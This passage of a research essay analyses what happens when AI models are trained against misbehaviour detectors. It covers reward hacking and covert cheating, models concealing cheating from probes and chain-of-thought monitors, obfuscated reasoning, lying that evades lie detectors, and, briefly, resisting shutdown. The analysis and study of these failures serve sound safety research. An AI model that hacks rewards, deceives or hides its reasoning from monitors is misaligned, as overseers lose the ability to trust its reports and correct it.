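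If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 2/5 of an hour of each. That would save a fifth of an hour, and no way of weighting the two marks would make studying the best choice. In general, studying can be the best strategy only if

α(study, test) / α(cheat, test) + α(study, homework) / α(copy, homework) ≥ 1

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version of this for any number of actions and features. If some mix of actions produces at least as much of every feature as a single desired action does, with less effort, no rule that rewards higher features can encourage the desired action. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can. The size of the budget and the functions fᵢ affect which weights work, but not whether suitable weights exist.

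A reward of the form R_task − λs is also a weighted sum. The test corresponds to the task, the homework to a low detector score, and λ to the weight of the homework relative to the test. Honest work does well on both the task and the detector. If cheating helps only with the task and concealment helps only with the detector, a policy must both cheat and conceal to match honest work. With the student's numbers and constant returns, any λ between 0.5 and 2 would favor honest work. A larger λ would favor getting a low detector score over doing the task, for instance by returning an empty answer.

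A covert cheat can also raise both measures. If a unit of effort spent on cheating adds 2.5 points to each measure and a unit of honest work adds 2, then 0.8 units of cheating can replace one unit of honest work, and no choice of λ makes honest work the better option. In the student example, studying was the better option because the same effort raised both measures, but it loses that advantage when cheating does so too.

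The comparison is inexact in several ways. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, no action can lower a feature, but cheating often leaves signs that raise a detector's score. The model therefore underestimates detectors. In the student example, if each unit of cheating also made the answer look one point less innocent, replacing a unit of honest work would take 1.56 units of effort instead of 1.33.

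In another respect, the model is too optimistic because it assumes that people find the best response to a rule. A policy moves in small steps from where it starts and can get stuck with a worse response. The model also has no counterpart to rarity, and distance corresponds only loosely to effort. Nor does a policy have a fixed budget of effort to divide between honesty and cheating.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator also knows how much each kind of effort contributes to each feature. They call this an important assumption, and a developer can't make it about the ways a policy might cheat. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies cases where the people being judged don't fully know the rule or how their features affect one another. It shows that finding a rule that encourages the right effort can be computationally hard even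 when both sides have complete information.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn against aiming for a rule that behavior can't affect at all. Nobody could game such a rule, but it couldn't encourage improvement either. A detector that a developer keeps entirely out of training has the same limitation. It remains useful as a check because it doesn't influence the policy, but for the same reason it doesn't make the policy more honest.

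### Reporting the truth or what the evaluator would believe

In the student example, dishonesty is tempting because it earns marks faster. Training can also favor concealment when it earns no more than honesty, because concealment is easier to learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers.

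Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the world into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers about every scene that people understand. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake picture of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there.

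If people label every training scene correctly, both reporters earn full reward. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator because it reproduces them, and under strong optimization even a small error rate can be decisive. Suppose people mislabel 3% of scenes, and the reporter earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the label. The direct translator then earns 0.97 on average and the human simulator earns 1. With β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of getting the human simulator rather than the direct translator by only 1.35. With β = 0.01, which means stronger optimization, it multiplies them by 20.

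With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to reach through training. The direct translator is plausibly simpler, because the predictor's state already represents what happened and the translator only has to learn how each human concept corresponds to that state. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world.

Christiano and colleagues answer that this advantage may disappear as the predictor grows. The size of the human simulator depends only on how people think, but the direct translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's representation of the world moves further from the human one. If the predictor represented a room as a collection of atoms, for example, a reporter would have to do a lot of work just to count the people in it. At some point it might be simpler to imitate a person watching the video.

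"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that take a long time to compute their answers. This should favor the direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over the human simulator, which must reason from the video as a person would. However, it may be possible to tell what people will believe before it is clear what is true. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft hasn't happened yet. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop there and answer that it is safe.

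These cases are deliberately extreme. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work however the predictor represented the world, so they rejected any method that failed in even one conceivable case. They found it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer, and they thought that penalties on computing time gave direct translation a meaningful advantage. They didn't claim that real models would learn the human simulator. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

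Some fixes fail when the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up, considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator mostly ignores it. But a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. With this change, the human simulator will still be much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

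The reporter in this story is a kind of detector, and the story shows how a detector can go wrong during training. The story also applies to a policy trained against a monitor, which can get a low score either by being honest or by anticipating what the monitor would conclude. An honest policy loses reward whenever the monitor wrongly flags good work, just as the direct translator does when a label is wrong.

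Rewarding honesty doesn't help if training can't find an honest behavior to reward. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. Nearly all numbers that pass this test are prime, but a few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass for every a. Suppose someone knew only this test and used it to search for a prime with some unusual property. If primes rarely had the property and composite numbers often did, the search could easily return a composite number that passes the test.

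A model might similarly predict reassuring camera images without having any practical way to tell real safety from tampering. Gradient descent then couldn't teach it to report the difference, however large the reward. In its post, the Alignment Research Center calls this an extremely weird situation and says it knows of no clear example. Better tests for primes do exist, although people found them long after the simpler one. Still, the Center gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It also discusses making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than the real task.

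### How robust a penalty needs to be

Neel Nanda's defense of training on model internals, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, relies on the same comparison between concealment and honest behavior. He accepts that any penalty creates pressure to break it, but says that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If the model can only do well on the task by breaking the penalty, the penalty has to be very robust. If the model can also do well in a desirable way, breaking the penalty only has to be harder for gradient descent than finding that desirable way, which he considers a much lower bar. Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls this idea "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the method that computes the gradients.

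In the example with honest work, the same penalty can pass this test on some tasks and fail it on others. Getting past the detector always costs 0.56. Honest work costs 0.17 when it succeeds 90% of the time, so the penalty passes easily, but it costs 0.57 when it succeeds 50% of the time, so the penalty narrowly fails.

As evidence, Nanda cites a paper he co-wrote on concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT, 2025), and says that the idea "seems to somewhat work" there. Ablating a concept means deleting its direction from the model's activations. Nanda lists this as one way to use a model's internals in training, separate from adding a probe's score to the loss or the reward. The difference matters for his argument because deleting a direction, unlike adding a penalty, doesn't in itself reward concealment. It makes one way of doing the task harder, so training may settle on another. The model could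 still learn to represent the same concept along other directions, but training puts little pressure on it to do so if a desirable solution fits the data equally well.

Success with ablation is therefore encouraging for Nanda's general point, but it is weaker evidence about penalties on a detector's score. It is also most relevant when the desired behavior can earn full reward. One of Nanda's examples of shaping generalization is teaching a model a narrow kind of misbehavior without making it more broadly misaligned. The model can learn the narrow behavior perfectly without the broader change, so avoiding that change need not reduce its reward. His other example, reward hacking, seems harder. A model often hacks a difficult task because honest work earns less reward, and training can then heavily disfavor honest work.

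Applying Nanda's test in advance would require estimating how often honest work succeeds and how often the model cheats covertly before training. A developer can measure how often honest work succeeds, at least on tasks with reliable answers. Covert cheating is much harder to measure because the detector misses most of it, and its starting share strongly affects the result. In the original example, where honest work succeeds half the time, 89% of the work would be honest after training if covert cheating started at 0.1% instead of 1%. If it started at 10%, with correspondingly less overt cheating, 8% of the work would be honest.

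Nanda wants to address such uncertainty by running the experiments. A commenter on his essay worries about what developers will do in the meantime. The commenter thinks AI companies tend to assume that a useful technique causes no concealment until someone proves it does. If training against a detector that reads the model's internals appeared to stop reward hacking, the commenter thinks they would probably adopt it even without an independent detector to confirm the result. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily check whether concealment occurs, but that critics would also have to show that the technique fails at its job or breaks an interpretability tool that really matters.

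## Detectors that degrade without being trained against

Developers can use a held-out detector to tell that something went wrong during training, but not that a penalty on detection caused it, because detectors also get worse in training runs whose reward has nothing to do with them. If most failures happened this way, a detector could stop working even if developers kept it out of training.

Ordinary training can degrade a detector by changing the activations or reasoning it reads, or by producing misbehavior unlike the examples it learned from. Training pressure on a model's final output can also affect the model's reasoning.

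### Changed activations and unfamiliar misbehavior

A probe's weights stay fixed while the network changes, so any training that shifts the activations along the probe's direction also shifts its scores. The old threshold can then be wrong, and the AUROC can also fall if the scores of honest and dishonest texts shift by different amounts. This resembles an extremal Goodhart effect, except that the training wasn't optimizing the probe's score.

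Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI studied deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), using a coding environment where models start hard-coding test results on their own. In *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about this work, bigsnarfdude (2026) looks at the runs where the detector penalty had a weight of zero and reports that the AUROC of probes from outside the coding domain fell from 0.991 to 0.376. That is worse than chance, but reversing the scores would give 0.624, so they still carried some information. These numbers come from the blogger's reading of one figure, so I wouldn't rely much on their exact values.

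Misbehavior can also change when nobody penalizes detection, because some cheats earn more task reward than others. In the worked example, overt and covert cheating earned the same reward, so the catch rate stayed at 88% without a penalty. If overt cheating instead earns 0.8 and covert cheating earns 1, the model shifts toward covert cheating, and the same detector's catch rate falls to 77% with β = 0.1 and to 43% with β = 0.05.

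This could easily happen in practice. A detector's examples come from cheating that someone has already noticed. Developers tend to fix the flaws that allowed it, so the cheats that still work are mostly ones missing from those examples.

A developer can run the original probe in two ways to tell whether training changed the model's activations, its misbehavior, or both. If the probe fails when the trained model processes a fixed set of old, labeled answers, the activations have changed. If the probe fails when a frozen copy of the original model processes the trained model's new answers, the misbehavior has changed.

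A reasoning monitor depends on the model's written reasoning still reflecting what the model does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list three ways that training can weaken this connection: compressing the reasoning, optimizing against a monitor, and generalizing from synthetic documents. Only optimizing against a monitor requires a detector in the reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds flawed task rewards to the list.

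### How pressure on outputs reaches the reasoning

OpenAI researchers proposed keeping models' reasoning readable by training them only against monitors of their output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, shows two ways this training can still obfuscate the reasoning.

One cause is generalization. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start writing safe-looking reasoning.

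The other mechanism comes from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. An answer y consists of reasoning z followed by an output o, and its probability is π(z) · π(o | z). The basic update from earlier therefore splits into two parts:

(R − R̄) · [ ∇ log π(z) + ∇ log π(o | z) ]

The same reward multiplies both. Reasoning that tends to lead to well-graded outputs becomes more probable, even if the grader never sees it.

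For example, suppose a grader subtracts 1 whenever an output mentions a shortcut. The model mentions it in 80% of outputs when its reasoning discussed the shortcut, and in 20% when its reasoning didn't. The average penalty is then 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so training makes the model discuss the shortcut less often in its reasoning. This pressure disappears if the model learns to leave the shortcut out of its outputs regardless of its reasoning, because the penalty is then the same in both cases. How much the reasoning changes depends partly on whether the model learns to stop discussing the shortcut in its reasoning or mentioning it in its outputs first.

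The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Having a separate model write the reasoning should limit generalization through shared weights, but that model would still get credit for reasoning that leads to approved outputs. Leaving the output grader's score out of the update to the reasoning would remove that credit, but not the generalization. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations and reports that they are a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, which means that at least one of the two improved, by a large or small amount, and neither got worse.

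I would count this spillover as partly a Goodhart effect, because training optimizes against a detector, just a different one. The signs that a reasoning monitor relies on tend to occur together with the signs that the output monitor penalizes, so suppressing one can suppress the other. In the British monetary episode, narrow money stayed reliable while the Bank of England watched a different measure, but a held-out reasoning monitor may not stay reliable when a model is trained against an output monitor.

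### The same run with and without the penalty

A developer can measure how much penalizing detection degrades a detector by training the same starting model twice, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps, with the penalty in only one run. Any decline in the detector's performance during the run without the penalty must have another cause. The additional decline in the run with the penalty is the penalty's effect.

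Wehner and Fritz made this comparison with their toxicity probes and found little difference. *The Obfuscation Atlas* makes the same comparison for deception probes. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison for reasoning monitors, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*.

They trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, in three main environments, each with a flaw in its task reward:

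- In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs and sees two tests. Passing both earns full reward, but a third, hidden test checks whether the program works in general.
- In BigMath, the model answers hard mathematics questions, and the grader accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In Lean4, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The grader only checks that the result compiles, so a trivial statement earns full reward.

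To make sure cheating would occur, the researchers first fine-tuned the MBPP model on examples of cheating and put hints in the BigMath prompt. The monitor, also a Qwen model, read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. One group of runs used only the task reward. A second added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged innocent. A third kept both rewards and added one based on mutual information, which encourages outputs that depend on the reasoning.

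They report the monitor's accuracy, which is the share of all its verdicts that were correct. This isn't the catch rate, but the two are related by

A = h·c + (1 − h)·t

where A is the accuracy, h the share of answers that cheat, c the catch rate, and t the share of other answers that the monitor correctly clears. Since t must lie between 0 and 1, the catch rate must lie between (A − (1 − h))/h and A/h. When nearly every answer cheats, that is a narrow range. The last column below gives these limits, calculated from the published averages over the final 100 steps.

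| Environment | Reward | Answers that cheat | Monitor accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 96% | 92% | 92–97% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 72% | 28% | 1–40% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + mutual information | 12% | 89% | 7–100% |
| BigMath | Task | 99% | 32% | 31–32% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 97% | 6% | 3–7% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + mutual information | 1% | 94% | 0–100% |
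| Lean4 | Task | 85% | 16% | 1–19% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor | 98% | 1% | 0–1% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor + mutual information | 26% | 51% | 0–100% |

MBPP gives the clearest evidence for selection. The monitor caught nearly all the cheating when the model was trained with the task reward alone, but at most 40% when the monitor reward was added. Cheating fell from 96% to 72% of answers, but undetected cheating rose from at most 8% of all answers to at least 43%. The model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then went back to cheating once its reasoning no longer revealed it.

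Even so, the high catch rate without the penalty may overstate how well the monitor detects cheating. The monitor was instructed to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating, so it would flag reasoning that contained almost nothing. A language model scored these runs 0.8 out of 4 for how completely the reasoning explained the answers. And a monitor that flagged every answer would have been right 96% of the time.

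On BigMath, most cheating went undetected even without the penalty. The model wrote what looked like mathematical reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The task reward probably gave it no reason to do anything else, because a negative number earns full reward whatever the reasoning contains. The monitor reward cut the catch rate from about 32% to at most 7%. The model cheated in nearly every answer in both runs, so a difference in the amount of cheating can't explain the drop.

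On Lean4, the monitor caught less than a fifth of the cheating without the penalty and almost none with it. Cheating was also more common with the penalty (98%) than without it (85%).

Anwar and colleagues describe the falls in accuracy on BigMath and Lean4 under the task reward alone as obfuscation. But accuracy can fall even if the monitor gets no worse at judging cheating or other answers. When they repeated the Lean4 experiment with Gemma, another open model, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17% while cheating rose from 6% to 83%. A monitor that always caught 5% of cheating and cleared 78% of other answers would produce both accuracy figures. So the whole fall could have come from an increase in cheating that the monitor would have missed from the start.

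The catch rate could be that low at the start, because early "cheating" on Lean4 may include honest mistakes. A translation that compiles but gets the meaning wrong counts as cheating even if the model was trying to get it right, while the monitor is instructed not to flag honest errors. Showing that the reasoning became harder to monitor would require the catch rate on deliberate cheating at both the start and the end. The comparison between runs with and without the monitor reward doesn't have this problem on BigMath, where the limits on the catch rate are narrow and don't overlap.

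The results also fit the earlier argument about the difficulty of honest work. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded only genuine solutions, the model ended up solving 78% of MBPP tasks, 24% of BigMath questions and 34% of Lean4 tasks. Under the monitor reward, cheating was least common on MBPP, where the model could solve the largest share of tasks honestly.

They got broadly similar results on MBPP with two models from other families, and with a different monitor. But these are small models in environments built to make cheating easy, and each Lean4 result with Qwen averages only two runs.

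### What the mutual-information reward changed

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can't raise an ideal monitor's accuracy, compared with reading only the prompt, by more than

√( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) )

where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, Y whether the answer cheats, and I the mutual information between Y and Z once X is known. If I is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the reasoning adds at most 20 percentage points. Developers usually can't measure I during training, because they don't know which answers cheat. The researchers therefore rewarded the mutual information between the reasoning and the whole output, which needs no labels.

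For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers. The reward for one of them depends on

log π(o | z, x) − log( average of π(o | zₖ, x) )

where the average runs over the reasoning in all 16. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after any of the 16, as with a stock cheat that follows generic reasoning, the difference is zero.

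The mutual information between the reasoning and the output can be high even when the reasoning contains no information about cheating. For example, reasoning that chooses a program's variable names helps predict the output, but not whether the program works. The mutual-information reward should help most when combined with the monitor reward. The monitor reward favors honest-looking reasoning, and the mutual-information reward favors outputs that follow from the reasoning. An output that follows from honest-looking reasoning is more likely to be an honest attempt.

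Cheating did fall sharply when the researchers combined the two, to 12% on MBPP, 1% on BigMath and 26% on Lean4. But the model solved fewer tasks than when they rewarded only genuine solutions: 71% instead of 78% on MBPP, 19% instead of 24% on BigMath and 23% instead of 34% on Lean4.

It's less clear that the monitor got better at catching the remaining cheating. It was 94% accurate on BigMath, but a monitor that cleared every answer would have been 99% accurate, and the published averages are consistent with it catching almost any share of the cheating. Undetected cheating must still have become much rarer, because so little cheating was left.

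The evidence for the proposed mechanism also has gaps. Anwar and colleagues write that the monitor reward lowered mutual information further than the task reward alone in all three environments, but their final figures show a lower value only on BigMath. On Lean4, they found only a weak relation between mutual information and monitor accuracy throughout training.

In a fourth environment, the researchers set the rewards against each other by asking a smaller model to solve equations while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. They trained it five times with the mutual-information reward. In one run the model stopped misleading the monitor, in three it misled the monitor partly, and in one it misled the monitor almost completely but failed to solve the equations. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret gets the same reward as reasoning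 that anyone can read.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues further trained three models whose reasoning had become less informative, using a mutual-information objective. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. In models that had not lost monitorability, the same objective helped both reasoning monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behavior better.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

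OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview gives no cause for the decline in monitorability and says OpenAI is still investigating.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor answered questions about what the model had done, using only its chain of thought, only its actions, or both. In tests that didn't push the model to evade monitoring, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read the chain of thought, with or without the actions. It scored higher when the monitor read only actions.

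OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and one involving patients' opinions. In another test, Astra tended to describe a way around a coding restriction as ordinary program design, while Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate obfuscation. None of this explains why Astra came to write less informative reasoning.

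OpenAI also measured how well the models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Unlike in previous models, this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is "fairly confident" that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant degree and "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain the difference. The first statement covers only direct grading, so spillover from graders that saw only outputs could still have contributed.

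*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who believes that the drop in monitorability comes from a jump in intelligence. The essay agrees that greater capability explains much of the drop, but argues that the drop is too large for capability to be the whole explanation. It notes that OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces control over reasoning, the opposite of what happened with Astra. It suggests that the pretraining data may also have contributed, since it may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

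One of the essay's main pieces of evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which estimated how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. According to the essay, Astra's general capabilities would suggest between 5 and 9 minutes. But the Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Astra and Sol also differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what caused the gap. Training the same model with and without a single change could isolate the effect of that change.

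## Detector properties that could make honest behavior the cheaper path

A penalty on detection makes a model more honest only when concealment costs the policy more than honest work does, in lost reward and in rarity. Developers can lower the cost of honest work by changing the task. They can also choose a detector that raises the cost of concealment, and researchers have proposed several properties that might do so:

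- The detector catches covert misbehavior as well as the obvious kind.
- It reads information that the misbehavior can't do without.
- It covers the model's reasoning, actions and output together.
- It reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, which training can't change.
- It rewards reasoning in a way that doesn't conflict with the reward for the outcome.

Steven Byrnes has proposed changing the model instead, so that a detector's score can affect what a system wants but not what it believes.

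### Catching covert misbehavior

The detector in the worked example flags 90% of overt cheating and 10% of covert cheating. Suppose a developer can improve only one of those rates and everything else stays the same, with honest work succeeding half the time, λ = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Detector | Catch rate before training | Honest work after training | Undetected cheating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
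| Original | 88% | 47% | 47% |
| Flags 99% of overt cheating | 97% | 47% | 47% |
| Flags 50% of covert cheating | 89% | 97% | 1% |

A developer who tested all three detectors on the original model would pick the one that is better on overt cheating, because it catches 97% of all cheating. But it makes almost no difference in training, because the penalty had already removed the incentive to cheat overtly. The detector that flags half of covert cheating looks barely better than the original detector before training, but training with it makes nearly all answers honest. With these settings, each 10-percentage-point increase in the detection rate for covert cheating divides the odds of covert cheating relative to honest work by about 2.7, so a 40-point increase divides them by about 55.

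False alarms have the opposite effect. If the developer reached the 50% detection rate by lowering the threshold, and this raised the share of honest work flagged from 2% to 20%, only 83% of answers would be honest. A heavier penalty can partly replace a better detector. With the original detector, raising λ from 1 to 5 gives 96% honest work, because the detector flags covert cheating five times as often as honest work. But no value of λ helps against a cheat that the detector flags no more often than honest work.

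In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested how good a detector has to be when lying is rewarded. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some facts given to an assistant, a question about them, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

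Cundy and Gleave simulated two groups of raters. Cheap raters can't spot lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive raters spot lies and reject them. They fitted a linear probe on 5% of the examples and sent every answer it flagged to the expensive raters. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. The simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

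They then trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on these ratings in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers and a reward model fitted to the ratings scores them.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70% of lies, though the paper's figure for this threshold varies from about 60% to 75%. One policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of answers, and one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. Policies trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates. The best of these policies were more honest than the original model, which lied in 22% of answers.

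The switch comes much earlier than the rewards alone would suggest. A policy that always lies, and whose lies the detector catches at a rate c, earns on average

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

Lying earns more than the 1 point for the truth only if c, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. If the policy had told the same kinds of lies as the dataset, a detector that caught 57% of them would have left it with 0.29 points per answer, far less than it would have earned by being honest. Lying scored higher because the policy had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the lying policies had a very high probability of evading the detector used in their training.

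The KL penalty mattered most for detectors with a middling catch rate. At about 70%, lying fell toward zero as the researchers raised the penalty, but when they lowered its coefficient β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty made much less difference at a catch rate of about 90%, and with DPO it made no significant difference at any strength. Cundy and Gleave attribute the DPO result to exploration, because a policy that learns from fixed pairs never tries out lies of its own and so gets little information about which ones the detector would miss. This fits the premise that training has to find covert misbehavior before it can reinforce it.

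*The Obfuscation Atlas* found a similar result using deception probes in a coding environment. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, concealment emerged in both the models' activations and their outputs, but a strong KL penalty combined with a high penalty for detection produced honest policies.

I think the most serious doubt about these results is whether a high catch rate removed the reward for lying or only made the rewarded lies hard for training to find. When a detector catches 95% of lies, the one in twenty it misses still scores 2 points, and a policy that told only such lies would outscore an honest one. With β = 0.1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the formula for the best policy, taken literally, would heavily favor telling only those lies, but the training run didn't reach that policy.

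One likely reason is that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, which learned directly from the true rewards. It recognized about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. They doubt that this explains everything, because lying dropped from about 90% to about 25% between those two catch rates. But policies trained with the second reward model, which learns more from the same data, became honest only above a catch rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. More capable models may likewise learn from fewer examples, so the catch rate needed for honesty may rise over time.

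Raising the catch rate also produces false alarms. To catch more than 99% of lies, the probe had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiment, these false alarms cost only money, because the expensive raters cleared the truthful answers. In a cheaper variant, every flagged answer lost reward without review, as it would under an ordinary detector penalty. Lying in this variant fell as the catch rate rose to 90%, but increased again beyond that. These results were preliminary, and the increase came partly from a single policy.

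Cundy and Gleave recommend catch rates above 90%, training methods with little exploration, strong KL penalties toward an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. They question whether strong KL penalties are practical, because developers of reasoning models use weaker and weaker ones. They tested only one dataset and found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. But the probes improved with size, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion weights to 0.995 at 70 billion.

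Testing a detector only on a fixed list of known cheats can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose the worked example included a third kind of cheat that starts at 0.1% of answers and that even the improved detector flags only 10% of the time. After training, this cheat would make up about 10% of answers with β = 0.1 and about 88% with β = 0.05. So a detector needs a good catch rate on any cheat the policy can find during training, which a test on past cheating can't measure.

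### Reading what the misbehavior needs

A detector could also make covert cheating less rewarding without catching more of it. If the model can't hide the features a probe reads without impairing its own reasoning, its covert cheating will succeed less often. Suppose hiding those features lowers the success rate of covert cheating from 100% to 60%, while the detector still flags only 10% of it. The net reward for covert cheating is then 0.50, the same as if the detector flagged half of it, and honest work again makes up 97% of answers.

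On this view, how much training degrades a detector depends on how easily the model can hide the relevant features and how much it gains from the misbehavior. If a model resists shutdown because staying active helps with almost any goal it might have, it gains a lot from resisting, and a probe that reads only a few features would probably stop detecting the behavior. Training against a detector is more likely to work on a shallow habit of cheating early in training, especially if the detector reads something central to how the model represents its task. Before training on a detector, a developer should be able to explain why giving up the misbehavior would be easier for the model than hiding the features the detector reads. Few developers could explain this for a linear probe, since high accuracy isn't enough to show it.

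The ideal tool for understanding models would be "robust-to-training", Evan Hubinger's term in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) for a tool that keeps giving correct answers even when developers train directly on its output. In his example, a developer penalizes a model whenever the tool reports that it cares about gold coins. If the tool is robust, it will stop reporting this only when the model has stopped caring about gold coins.

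Hubinger also distinguishes tools for understanding part of a model, such as what one component does, from tools that can determine whether a certain kind of goal exists anywhere in the model. The second kind matters more for safety, because a model with one safe component may still have a dangerous one elsewhere. A linear probe reads one direction in one layer, so even a probe that was fully robust to training would guarantee something only about that direction.

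In 2022 he described progress on robust tools, even for single parts of a model, as "essentially nonexistent". He expected progress to require understanding training itself. If a developer knew why gradient descent had changed a weight to make the model look more interpretable, they could tell whether the change had really made it more interpretable or had only exploited a flaw in the tool. As a modest first goal, he suggested adding a transparency measure to training and showing that it definitely removes some feature that every model otherwise develops. He thought a robust tool for whole models, if it worked on models that weren't actively trying to deceive their developers, would bring a solution to alignment within reach.

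The erasure experiments by Belrose and colleagues suggest that models depend heavily on some features, but those models were not trained further to adapt to the erasure. If further training repaired three quarters of the damage in the example, so that hidden cheating succeeded 90% of the time, honest work would fall from 97% to 70%.

Commenters on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which sets out Byrnes's proposal, suggest two ways to tie a detector more closely to what a model needs. One is to recompute the probe from labeled honest and dishonest examples at every step and let the gradient pass through that computation too. The model would then gain nothing by moving the information to another linear direction, because the recomputed probe would still detect it. The commenter acknowledges that the model could still encode the information nonlinearly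 but doubts that training would usually lead there. However, a small network did learn such an encoding while experimenters kept refitting its probe, which is a reason to be less optimistic.

The other suggestion leaves the model's weights unchanged. An automated procedure improves a written prompt instead, and people read the finished prompt to see what the procedure has learned. The prompt only works if the model can understand it, so people can probably understand it too, at least while it remains in ordinary English. The developers give no feedback about safety until the end, so nothing rewards the procedure for hiding content from them. The method may not work for skills that a prompt can't teach.

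A model's internals may also contain no signal that a detector could use. The Alignment Research Center points out that if no efficient method can tell real safety from tampering, interpretability tools fail for the same reason that rewards for honest reports do. A developer could understand the model's computation completely and still be unable to tell whether it had predicted safety or tampering. That case is hypothetical, and the practical obstacle for now is that nobody has identified features that a model needs for misbehavior but not for honest work.

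### Watching reasoning, actions and output together

A model can evade a monitor that reads only its reasoning by changing what it writes there, even if the cheating is plain in its code. If the monitor also reads the code, the model has to hide the cheating in both places, and cheats that can be hidden in both may be rarer or less likely to succeed.

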